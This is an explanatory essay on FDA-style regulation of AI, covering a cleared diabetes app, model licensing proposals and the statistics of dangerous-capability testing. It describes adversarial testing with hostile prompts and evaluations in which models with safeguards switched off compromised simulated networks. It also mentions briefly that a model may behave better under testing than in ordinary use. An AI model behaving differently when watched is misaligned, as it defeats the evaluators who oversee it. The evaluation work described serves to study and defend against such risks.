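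UpDoc, a diabetes app that FDA cleared in December 2025, shows how narrow such a permission can be. A doctor sets the patient's insulin plan, including the starting dose, the maximum dose and the rules for adjusting the dose. The patient reports blood-sugar readings by voice or text, and the app uses the plan to calculate the next dose. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* restricts the app to adults with type 2 diabetes who have a prescription. Under the agreed change plan, UpDoc can add languages, new insulin products and some new dosing features, but the dosing logic must remain deterministic, meaning the same inputs always give the same dose. A major change to the intended use would need a new application (FDA).

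UpDoc markets the app as the first FDA-cleared medical software with a language model that talks to patients. According to *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, the model handles the conversation while a locked algorithm calculates the dose. FDA's summary mentions a "Conversation Service" but no language model. In September 2026 a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none enabled by generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. UpDoc's claim and the spokesperson's may both be true if FDA regarded the dose calculation as the device function and the conversation as a way of entering data.

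### Devices built on general language models

UpDoc's maker avoided the hardest problem by giving the language model no role in setting the dose. A device that generates the wording of its medical advice can't be restricted as tightly. FDA staff have said that one scientific challenge for the agency is defining the intended use of such a product when its inputs and outputs are open-ended.

FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper published in August 2026, states that it isn't guidance and doesn't change policy. It leaves open whether its ideas fit the agency's existing legal powers. But it is the clearest indication so far of how FDA might handle general models.

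FDA would rate each function on how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, lists suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy as low risk and advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital as high risk. The chest pain advice is high risk even though the software only provides information, and adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't lower the rating. Functions aimed at patients may rank higher than the same functions aimed at clinicians, because patients can't check the answer.

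Users can ask a generative device so many things, and it can answer in so many ways, that testing a representative sample may be impractical, according to a passage quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. The FDA is therefore considering an approach modelled on the training of doctors, who don't have to show they can handle every case they might meet. A device would first go through standardised tests of clinical knowledge, safety and reliability. Clinical checks would follow, ranging from a review of past cases to a full trial, depending on the risk.

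One proposed test checks whether a device stays within its approved use. Testers would try to push it outside that use with hostile prompts, emotional manipulation and long conversations that drift off the subject. The device would also fail if it refused too many legitimate requests. This comes close to a test of capability-specific approval, because it measures whether the permitted function works and the others stay blocked. However, a pass would show only that the testers didn't find a way around the limits.

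FDA would evaluate the finished device, not the general model inside it. Model developers could voluntarily file confidential information about their models for device makers to cite, but such a file would not authorise the model for any medical use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). Innolitics reports that FDA asks what would make the scheme useful when developers have "limited incentive to disclose". A supplier might also change the underlying model after a device is cleared, and FDA has asked for advice on how device makers should detect and respond to such updates.

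The agency has also asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this, arguing that a trial tests only one version of the software, while monitoring catches failures that nobody predicted. The change would also save its clients money. The benefit to patients is less clear, because monitoring finds some faults only after they have affected someone.

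FDA had received more than 500 comments by November, and they offered competing advice (RAPS's *GenAI*, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two scales but warns that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools. It also wants FDA to leave out software that doesn't meet the legal definition of a device. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that FDA hasn't explained which generative functions would meet that definition.

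Companies have reasons to stay outside the definition. A lawyer told MedTech Dive that most generative tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for example by sticking to administrative work. General chatbots are also outside that space, although nearly a quarter of language-model users in one study cited by MedTech Dive said they used the models for mental health.

### Kim's argument about off-label AI

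Kim (2026), in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, argues that the FDA lacks proper control over even the AI devices it regulates once doctors use them off-label. Drug trials at least establish safe doses, which limit the danger of off-label prescribing, but device makers often run no comparable trials. Kim reports that 96% of the AI devices authorised so far came through the 510(k) route, and cites a 2024 study which found that makers had disclosed a clinical trial for only 3% of devices.

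Kim's main example is Brainomix 360 Triage Stroke, which examines brain scans and alerts a doctor to suspected strokes so that urgent cases are reviewed first. The FDA cleared it for prioritising cases, not for diagnosis, but its model has to recognise signs of stroke to prioritise them. If doctors notice that the alerts are usually right, they may start treating them as diagnoses, and this could become normal practice before anyone has studied it.

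Kim then explains that a catheter is a tube with a known diameter and flow rate, so doctors can judge from these physical properties whether an unapproved use elsewhere in the body might work. They can't predict all of a drug's effects this way, so researchers have to test them. Kim argues that a neural network is more like a drug, yet FDA assesses it by methods designed for devices like catheters. He proposes clinical trials that observe how practitioners actually use AI, and considers moving medical AI to FDA's drug division or to its own new centre.

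In a review Kim cites, 70 of 86 radiology AI systems did worse on data from outside their original training and test sets, though about half lost five percentage points or less. If accuracy can fall when the task stays the same, doctors have little reason to assume it will hold for a different task.

But Kim overstates the "complete lack of testing requirements" for devices. UpDoc had to supply software tests, a risk analysis and studies of whether patients and clinicians could use the app safely. FDA's summary does mark clinical studies as "not applicable", which supports Kim's narrower complaint that a device may be cleared without evidence from treating patients.

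The comparison with drugs also supports his remedy less than he suggests. Trials show what dose patients with one disease can tolerate, but not whether the drug helps people with another disease. Radley and colleagues found that most off-label prescribing lacked good evidence, even though drugs go through trials. Moving AI to the drug division could improve the evidence for approved uses but leave unapproved uses untested.

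The stroke example does not involve actual harm. Kim calls the shift from triage to diagnosis conceivable, and the product makes this harder by sending an alert without highlighting the suspicious part of the scan. He also accepts that off-label use is often essential, particularly for children. A strict ban on using AI outside its label could deprive some patients of the best tool available. Off-label use is a more serious worry with a general language model, which a user can apply to a new task just by asking.

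### What prescribers and pharmacies contribute

The drug system allows this gap between approved and actual use because licensed professionals usually control patients' access to drugs. The doctor examines the patient, knows the diagnosis, and can weigh an untested treatment against the alternatives. Doctors who prescribe recklessly can be sued or lose their licence. The pharmacist checks the prescription, may notice a dangerous combination, and controls how much of the drug the patient receives. For thalidomide, the pharmacist also confirms that the safety conditions are met.

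FDA's digital health rules also rely on clinicians. UpDoc needs a prescription and a doctor's dosing plan. A current FDA pilot lets selected companies offer certain digital devices before authorisation while they collect data, but only alongside outpatient treatment that a clinician supervises (FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*).

A public chatbot has no prescriber or pharmacist. The user chooses the purpose, judges the answer and decides whether to act on it. The company can read the request but usually can't confirm who sent it or why. Proposals for an "FDA for AI" tend to borrow the trials that come before approval, but doctors and pharmacists do much to keep drug use within reasonable bounds afterwards. Marketing rules would transfer to AI more easily. A regulator could forbid a company to advertise its chatbot as a therapist, but people could still ask it for therapy.

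A company that hosts its model could do part of the pharmacy's job by checking users' credentials before giving them access to a restricted capability. This would resemble the thalidomide programme more than an ordinary indication, because it would control who can use the capability but largely let those users decide what to use it for. Developers of open-weight models can't control access this way.

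## What would a licence for a whole model involve?

AI has no prescribers or pharmacists, so some advocates of regulation would put the main check before release. The developer of a powerful model would need a government licence to release it, and perhaps to train it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed something like this to a US Senate subcommittee in 2023. He wanted an agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away, according to *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), a study by the AI Now Institute, an American research group.

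### The case for licensing models

In the same year, Anderljung and colleagues set out the reasoning behind such a licence. The 24 authors included academics and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They were worried about frontier models, meaning highly capable general-purpose models that might do severe harm, for instance by enabling a non-expert to make a biological weapon. Their case has three premises: dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly, misuse is hard to prevent after release, and models spread.

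Capabilities come as a surprise partly because users try things that testers don't. The paper quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that a company has to deploy a model to a million people before it discovers some of what the model can do. Misuse is hard to prevent because some users find ways around safeguards, and because harm often depends on context the developer can't see, such as whether the model's skill at writing copy is being used for a company newsletter or a propaganda campaign.

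Models spread because using one costs far less than training one, so many more people can afford to misuse a model than to build one. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. Competitors can also catch up by themselves. About seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, DeepMind had a model that outperformed it. Anderljung and colleagues concede that their examples may not be typical. The LLaMA case is the more worrying of the two, because a regulator can at least supervise a rival company.

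Suppose a company releases a model without knowing that it can help design a pathogen. By the time anyone notices, people whom regulators can't reach may already have copies. Rules for hospitals or power stations won't stop someone who works in neither from misusing the model. Anderljung and colleagues therefore wanted checks before release as well as after it. But they thought licensing was justified only where the evidence pointed to large-scale harm and other rules looked inadequate. They also warned that it might overburden the developers of the models that existed in 2023.

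### Which models would need a licence?

Ideally, a developer should know before training a model whether the law will cover it. A threshold based on computing power makes this possible, which is its main attraction. Anderljung and colleagues suggest, as an example, covering any general-purpose model whose training takes more than 10^26 operations, which is 100 trillion trillion calculations such as multiplications. The number is objective, and a developer that can afford so much computing can probably also afford to comply. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the same figure for reporting requirements until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the EU uses a lower threshold.

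A regulator could instead keep a list of dangerous capabilities and require a licence for any model that has one of them. This fits the purpose of the law more closely, but someone would have to test a model to find out whether the law requires it to be tested. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that developers would have a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities, because finding one would bring the model under the law. Anderljung and colleagues also worry that regulators would keep lengthening the list.

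Another option is to cover only models likely to outperform the best model that regulators already consider safe. The law would then cover fewer models as regulators learned more. However, a new training method could make a model dangerous even if it was expected to be weaker.

Spending is easier to measure than capability. As amended, California's SB 1047 applied to models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost at least $100 million in computing. Ball and Ramakrishnan would base the test on the developer's annual spending instead of on the model.

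### Can efficient training outrun the threshold?

A fixed computing threshold loses accuracy as training methods improve, because the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged this in 2023. In September 2024, for example, OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained to reason before it answers, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although it was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Such models also do better when given more computing power while answering, which a training threshold doesn't count.

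Even the total computing used to train a model is open to dispute. A law would have to specify whether to include failed training runs, or the computing that another model used to generate the training data. Developers would have an incentive to count in whatever way kept them under the limit, and regulators would then have to audit their training records, which wouldn't make anyone safer.

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argued that nearly every major rule on frontier AI, in force or in draft, assumed that progress comes mainly from larger pretraining runs. Pretraining is the long first phase of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. If progress came from other methods, he expected more companies to reach the frontier, which would leave regulators without a short list of firms to watch. He recommended monitoring other inputs as well,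 including data, the computing power used to answer questions, and new algorithms.

Anderljung and colleagues suggest using a formula to lower the threshold as newer models do better on standard tests. This would help with models like o1-mini, but it would also cover many smaller developers, and computing is getting cheaper anyway. The threshold is therefore more useful for deciding whom to examine first than for showing that everything below it is harmless.

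### At what stage would a developer need a licence?

Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, describes three points at which a government could require a licence. In Smith's example, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre that supplies the computing power. OpenAI would need a development licence to train a frontier model there, and then a deployment licence to offer the finished model to customers. A simpler scheme could require only the deployment licence but make it depend on how safely the company had trained the model.

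A deployment licence resembles drug approval, but it comes too late to prevent some harms. Thieves can steal a model from a poorly secured data centre before its developer applies to release it. Companies also use new models internally and test them on small groups, and they may never release some of them. Anderljung and colleagues point to other fields in which the United States requires permission at the development stage. An experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before it can fly, and laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must register, undergo security checks and accept inspections.

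For a development licence, the government could require strong protection of the weights, a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment before each large training run. It would have little evidence about the model itself, because the model wouldn't exist yet.

### What would the developer have to show?

Under a licence, the developer has to prove that the model is safe. In an interview for *An FDA for AI?* (Hendrix, 2023), Connor Dunlop contrasted this with the UK's AI Safety Institute, which had just secured early access to companies' models but had to find the risks itself. If it found nothing, the company could go ahead. Dunlop co-wrote the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), a British study of how FDA-style oversight could apply to AI.

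Anderljung and colleagues would ask for two main kinds of evidence. Tests for dangerous capabilities would cover matters such as weapons design. They would measure what the model adds to the information and tools people already have, since a model that repeats a public textbook creates little extra danger. Tests of controllability would examine whether the model reliably does what its developer and users intend, and whether it resists attempts to make it misbehave. Outside experts would repeat and extend this work, with enough time and access to do it properly. The result would determine the terms of release:

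| Assessed risk | Example | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers school-level biology questions | No extra restrictions |
| No severe risk found, but considerable uncertainty | An assistant that can digest scientific literature but offers no new insights | Careful monitoring, perhaps for 12 months, and limits on who can get the weights |
| Severe risks, but some safe uses | An assistant that helps design vaccines but could also predict which pathogens would evade them | Identity checks, limits on fine-tuning and bans on some applications |
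| Severe risks that safeguards can't reduce enough | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture | No release, protection against theft and possibly deletion |

The third row is close to capability-specific approval. The regulator would license the whole model but forbid part of what it can do. The developer would have to keep vaccine design available while blocking work on pathogens that evade vaccines. Such a licence therefore depends on the developer's ability to separate two closely related capabilities.

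### Who would decide, and how could the decision change?

Smith considers two existing American departments as possible regulators. The Commerce Department has experience with AI testing and with export controls on advanced chips, while the Energy Department has national laboratories, supercomputers and long experience handling nuclear secrets. Congress could also create a new agency. Smith thinks the choice matters less than whether the regulator has technical staff, its own computing power and the ability to act quickly. In early 2024 he found that most of the expertise was in companies and universities.

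The Ada Lovelace Institute would give foundation models (general models on which other companies build products) their own regulator, and let existing agencies approve risky applications in their fields. It thinks an EU agency for AI should have far more money than Britain's civil aviation regulator, which has more than 1,000 staff and revenue of £140 million.

The licence would need regular review after the model's release. Anderljung and colleagues propose a light reassessment about every three months, and another before any large update, to take account of new prompting methods and tools. If the risk had risen, the developer would have to tighten its safeguards or withdraw the model. The regulator could revoke the licence, as financial regulators do with banks. The Ada Lovelace Institute would also require companies that host other people's models to remove those that prove harmful.

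All this works much better for a hosted model than for open weights, which nobody can recall once they are released. Anderljung and colleagues would therefore delay open release until it appears sufficiently safe. They also leave "large update" to be defined later, and it is difficult to define. Requiring approval for every small adjustment would overwhelm regulators, but exempting small adjustments would let a developer change a model substantially by making many of them.

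### Carpenter and Ezell's analysis of approval

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examine whether approval regulation, the method used for drugs, could work for frontier models. They define approval regulation as mandatory testing combined with a regulator's power to veto the firm's next step, such as selling the product.

A government can require tests without holding a veto, as Biden's order did when it made developers report results. But a firm that needs approval has a strong reason to run the tests the regulator wants, to run them the way the regulator wants, and to run more of them than it otherwise would. Drug companies also make most of their profit from new products, so even a successful firm wants a good reputation with the agency that will judge its next drug.

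Carpenter and Ezell identify six conditions that make this possible in medicine:

- The regulator can identify the product, which is usually a molecule.
- It can identify the firms that develop such products.
- Established tests can detect and measure the risks.
- Outsiders can see whether a firm has carried out the required tests.
- Firms can't easily develop and sell a product in secret.
- The industry is small enough to supervise, and doctors, insurers and professional bodies help to enforce the rules.

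A drug molecule stays the same after approval, but many different companies can fine-tune an AI model or connect it to new software, and each change may alter its risks. This makes it hard to say when a modified model needs a new licence. It also makes evidence harder to accumulate. Researchers can pool results from thousands of patients because they all took the same drug, whereas an incident involving one version of a model may reveal little about another. Licensing might also have to begin during development, because a thief could use an unreleased model, while a failed drug left on a shelf endangers hardly anyone.

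Testing raises a deeper problem. A drug trial works by counting known kinds of harm. If a drug damages the liver of one patient in a hundred, a trial of 1,000 patients should produce about ten cases, and doctors know how to recognise them. With frontier AI, experts may identify a possible harm but have no basis for estimating its probability, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. They may also fail to think of the harm at all. A larger trial won't solve either problem, because the testers don't know what to count or can't observe it often enough to calculate a rate.

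Developers use red teaming instead, in which experts attack a model to look for failures. Carpenter and Ezell compare it to the stress testing of banks. The people who ran stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis had not imagined a severe enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave better in a test than in ordinary use. Yet Carpenter and Ezell don't want regulators to ban everything that could conceivably end in disaster. Regulators would have to consider how people would respond to a danger as well as how bad it could get.

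Their third concern is enforcement. The US government employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and nothing comparable existed for AI developers. Even drug regulators struggle to hold firms to their promises. Companies agreed to 85 follow-up studies on drugs approved in 2008, but five years later they had completed 26. Small laboratories or foreign developers might escape the rules, although large training runs are hard to hide from the companies that supply the computing power.

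Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for approval may not exist yet, but could develop. American drug regulation began with weaker powers. A 1906 law let officials inspect products and remove them from sale, but they could not block a new drug until the 1930s. Crises and advances in pharmacology and statistics led to that stronger power. For AI, governments could start with registration, incident reports and standard tests, and use what they learn to design an approval scheme. It would help if frontier training stayed expensive enough to limit the number of developers, and if countries agreed on minimum requirements.

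This is a plausible approach to frequent, small-scale harms. It is much less reassuring about a pandemic, because the first incident report might come too late. Carpenter and Ezell recognise that the most severe risks could justify stricter rules from the start. Regulators therefore have the strongest reason to require approval for the risks that trials reveal least about.

### Should the review cover models or applications?

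The AI Now Institute published a memo on FDA-style regulation of AI in January 2024, after a meeting of experts on drug regulation and AI who did not always agree. The institute concludes that this kind of review works best for a particular application, where testers can check whether the product is safe and does its job. Testers of a base model would have to identify every possible harm in advance, which may be impossible. The institute suggests looking instead to financial regulation, which deals with risks that spread through a whole system. It takes no position on whether the United States needs a new AI agency.

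The institute would still require developers of foundation models to document their training data, because someone reviewing a medical chatbot needs to know what data went into the model underneath it. The FDA already uses confidential files to deal with companies that supply drug ingredients, and the AI Now Institute's *What Does the FDA Do?* suggests that these files could be a guide for foundation models.

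The Ada Lovelace Institute had come to a different conclusion a month earlier, after interviewing 20 experts. It wants one approval gate for the foundation model and a second for applications in high-risk areas. It argues that a risk such as racial bias may begin in the training data and reach thousands of products once the developer releases the model. If each application needs its own check, many companies have to look for the same fault, and some will miss it. A check at the source is cheaper and comes before the fault has spread.

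The institute concedes that the FDA mostly judges medical devices in narrow settings, that its methods may not detect a general model's unexpected capabilities, and that some risks appear only in an application. But it also thinks that foundation models are at least as complex as the highest-risk medical devices, and that a regulator can't leave the problem to companies that didn't train the model and know little about it.

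Both institutes want documentation from the developer and checks on risky applications, but only the Ada Lovelace Institute wants the release of the model itself to wait for approval. The AI Now Institute has the better argument when the model is used in a tool that summarises patient notes, because a reviewer can compare the summaries with the notes. The case for approval before release is stronger when the risk is help with a biological weapon, since someone who wants that help can ask the model directly and will never submit a product for review.

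### Delay, cost and capture

Opponents argue that licensing would slow innovation and protect the largest companies. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, whom the AI Now Institute quotes, call it a recipe for "technological stagnation". The drug industry offers some evidence for this view. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that a multi-stage clinical trial can cost tens of millions of dollars, which only large firms can afford.

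Dunlop replied in the Hendrix interview that frontier AI tends to concentrate in a few large companies anyway, because a single training run may cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Smaller developers could get help and lower fees, as they do from Europe's medicines regulator. Anderljung and colleagues add that checking a few models at the source would let small firms build products on them with more confidence. These replies hold only if the licence covers few models, so they weaken as the threshold falls. Carpenter and Ezell even suspect that approval works best when a few firms dominate an industry, because officials can keep track of them.

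Capture, where a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, is a harder problem. Frontier companies have much of the expertise that a licensing agency would need. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that the consultancy McKinsey advised the FDA on opioid policy while drug companies were paying McKinsey to help them sell opioids. The institute proposes compulsory fees from AI companies to give the regulator a secure budget. The AI Now Institute also sees value in such fees but warns that the FDA must regularly submit its budgets to the companies that pay its fees, which gives them leverage. Fees fixed by law would remove some of that leverage, but the agency would still need to recruit people who could earn more from the companies it regulates.

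### Restraint of speech

American law is particularly strict about prior restraint, in which the government blocks speech before anyone has heard it. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that AI models are information technologies with some First Amendment protection, and that a drug-like approval process for tools that generate speech sounds much like an unconstitutional prior restraint. The paper proposes relying instead on voluntary testing, shared standards and early access for people who defend computer networks.

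The AI Now Institute treats the constitutional question as open. It notes that the FDA's power begins when a company markets a drug, and suggests that a rule triggered by sale might raise fewer First Amendment concerns. Such a rule would help with restrictions on advertising, the kind the court limited in *Caronia*, but would do less to answer the broader claim that the model's own output is speech. It would also miss developers who give their weights away, and nobody can reverse those releases.

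### One verdict for thousands of uses

The FDA weighs benefit against risk separately for each indication, but a regulator licensing a general model would have to weigh the benefits of tutoring, programming and medical advice against the risks of fraud and weapons design in one decision. The AI Now Institute criticises AI policy for concentrating on harm and rarely requiring companies to prove benefits. A single proof of benefit is hard to imagine for a model with thousands of uses.

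Advocates can reply that the licence needn't cover every harm. Anderljung and colleagues want it to address only severe risks to public safety, and would leave discrimination, bad medical advice and other ordinary harms to other laws. The regulator would then only have to decide whether the model stays below a certain level of danger. But a model can be very useful for thousands of purposes and dangerous for one. If its developer can't reliably block the dangerous capability, the regulator has to accept the danger or deny everyone the benefits.

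### Regulating uses or developers instead

One rival approach is to regulate uses and let developers release models without permission. Regulators would then deal with concrete situations in fields they already know. But Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that legislators can't predict how people will use models whose abilities keep growing. They also expect such rules to slow adoption, because new technologies usually spread through experiments by many people, and companies would instead move decisions about AI up to senior managers. The more basic weakness is that criminals won't comply with rules on use the way a bank will.

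Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating developers that spend above a threshold, such as $1 billion a year. The duties could range from publishing basic safety information, through independent audits and a chief risk officer who reports to the board, to inspections as intensive as those at nuclear power plants. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't commit to any of these.

This approach avoids the difficulty of defining a new model. The company would report on major new capabilities in anything it is training, storing or running, and would do so at regular intervals rather than only when a release meets a technical definition. It would also have to disclose any decision likely to create a serious risk, whatever it called the resulting product. A company might try to evade the rules by splitting its spending among subsidiaries, but banking and labour law already have ways to treat related firms as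 one, and there are so few frontier developers that the split would be obvious.

Disclosure alone wouldn't stop a dangerous release, so a government that wanted a veto would have to add one. The spending trigger also leaves out developers who spend less. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that if dangerous capabilities spread to many cheaper developers, rules for the biggest companies would still be necessary but no longer sufficient. Governments might then need strict controls on possessing and using models, but these would threaten personal liberty and might not work without cooperation between countries. Ball and Ramakrishnan also favour heavy spending to make critical infrastructure harder to attack, and say they have no very good answer to the rest of the problem.

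## Can a capability be measured well enough to approve or forbid it?

Anderljung and colleagues would set the terms of a model's licence by testing it for dangerous capabilities. A regulator that approved capabilities one at a time would depend on such tests even more, because it would need a separate result for each capability. Testers have become good at showing that a model has a dangerous capability, but they find it much harder to show that a model lacks one.

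### How testers build a dangerous-capability test

Measuring a capability starts with a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, how they would do it and where a model could help them. One threat model for cyberattacks involves a criminal group with little expertise that wants to steal a company's data. Testers can't let the model attack a real company, so they choose proxy tasks that resemble the attack. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has studied more than 30 advanced AI systems, uses ranges to test for cyberattack capabilities. A range is a simulated network with a chain of vulnerabilities that the model has to work through without human help.

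The testers then decide how much effort to put into elicitation, including how many attempts the model gets and how much computing power it may use on each. They may also switch off the safeguards to find out what the model can do without them.

Finally, someone has to set a threshold, the result that would trigger a restriction. It might be one success in ten attempts, or success half the time at a price a criminal could afford. No experiment can determine the right threshold, because it depends on how much risk the regulator will accept.

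A proxy task can overstate or understate what a model could do in a real attack. AISI acknowledges that its ranges have lacked active defenders, defensive software and any penalty for setting off alerts, so a model that completes one might still fail against a company whose staff are watching. But a model that gets stuck halfway through a range might succeed in a real attack with help from a criminal who could complete the difficult step.

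### Why failures prove less than successes

A test score is a lower bound on what a model can do. If the model breaks into a simulated network even once, and the testers can rule out a fault in the test, it has the capability under those conditions. If it fails, the testers have learned only that their prompts, tools and budget didn't produce a success.

Chance adds to the uncertainty. Suppose a model attempts a task 100 times and never succeeds. If its true success rate per attempt is *p*, the probability of 100 failures is (1 − *p*)^100. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.03, so the testers can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3%. The same rule gave the upper limit on collisions for Tesla's test drives in Europe. The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and have the same success rate. It also applies only to the test conditions, so it puts no limit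 on how often an attacker with a better prompt could succeed.

A low success rate can still be dangerous if the attacker can try again. A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts (1 − 0.95^50). Repeated attempts help an attacker only if they can recognise a success. A hacker can see at once whether an attack has opened a server, but someone with 50 designs for a molecule may need a laboratory to find the one that works. Real attempts also may not be independent, because a model may fail for the same reason each time and a failed break-in may alert the defenders.

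A model that failed all 100 trials could still have a success rate of 3%, which would give an attacker with 50 attempts a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. To show a regulator with 95% confidence that the attacker's chance was below 5%, testers would need to see about 2,900 failures in a row.

### How much elicitation changes the result

In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Kojima, Gu and colleagues raised a model's accuracy on a set of arithmetic problems from 17.7% to 78.7% by adding the words "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. A tester who hadn't thought of this would have greatly underestimated the model. Newer models often reason this way without being asked, so the trick matters less now.

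The effects of tools are less predictable because they can vary from one model to the next. When Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5 on the card game Slay the Spire, letting it keep notes in files improved its play three times as much as it had for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8. A tester who expected the same benefit as on the older model would have underestimated it. Better models can also need less help. Earlier Claude models struggled with the game Pokémon FireRed even with software that gave them extra information, while Fable 5 finished it using only screenshots.

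Testers can also get more out of a model by letting it work for longer. On The Last Ones, an AISI cyber range with 32 steps, testers let some models use up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, according to AISI. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Performance was still rising at 100 million tokens, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, so the result depended partly on the limit the testers chose. AISI's estimates of how fast cyber capability is growing used a limit of only 2.5 million tokens.

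Small samples also make it hard to compare models. A later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, twice as often as the first. If the two versions were equally capable, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 37% of the time. The later version also beat Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had beaten, which is better evidence that it had improved.

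### The Zero Energy results

AISI and the security firm SpecterOps built a much harder range, Zero Energy. It has stronger security controls than AISI's earlier ranges and, unlike them, no weak path planted for the model to find. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 of 11 completed runs, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. The fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built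 or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

This is strong evidence that the capability is present. By the same reasoning, 12 successes out of 12 imply a true success rate of at least 78% under those conditions. The conditions favoured the models because AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. The results don't show how the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra behaves, or how it would fare against an alert security team.

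At $168 a run, the 2,900 failures needed as evidence that a model lacks a capability would cost about $490,000. A government could afford this for one task, but it would have to pay again for each capability, each new model and each promising elicitation method.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives a less uniform picture of the same model. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, set models to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware, and sorted the challenges by difficulty:

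| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on the first three levels. The testers' difficulty ratings evidently didn't match how difficult the challenges were for the models. A regulator that permitted "medium" hacking ability and banned "hard" would be relying on a distinction that these results don't support. The elite challenges also make the Zero Energy result harder to interpret, since one tester found a clear limit to GPT-6 Astra's ability and the other found none.

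Tests like these go out of date quickly, whereas a vehicle authority can use the same lane-keeping test for years. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and the models beat it the first time AISI used it. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that AISI had expected it to last a lot longer. AISI also measures progress by the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete reliably. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Newer models then outpaced that projection too.

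### Capabilities that nobody trained for

An experiment Anthropic described when it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suggests that a regulator couldn't draw up its list by asking developers what they trained a model to do. The models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of adeno-associated viruses, which researchers use to carry gene therapies into cells. Anthropic hadn't explicitly trained them for this task, yet they outperformed specialised protein models.

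The virus variants came from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company that had not published the results, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the answers. But Anthropic calls shell assembly the simplest viral trait to predict in this context, and predicting it is much easier than designing a dangerous virus. Anthropic was still concerned enough about such skills to restrict most biology and chemistry requests to Fable 5.

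Cyber capability seems to have developed in a similar way. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI considers it increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. If so, a developer can create a forbidden capability by improving a permitted one. Regulation 171 requires carmakers to declare every assistance function they install, but an AI developer can declare only the capabilities it has thought to look for, as Anthropic did when it chose to run the test behind the virus-shell result.

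### Long tasks and tasks without right answers

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures more general ability by what it calls a time horizon. It records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, most of them in software, and gives the same tasks to models. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours.

By early 2026, METR was running out of tasks hard enough for the best models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the exact figure literally. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The choice of statistical method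 also began to matter more. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, the estimates for recent models fell by up to 20%, while those for older models changed less.

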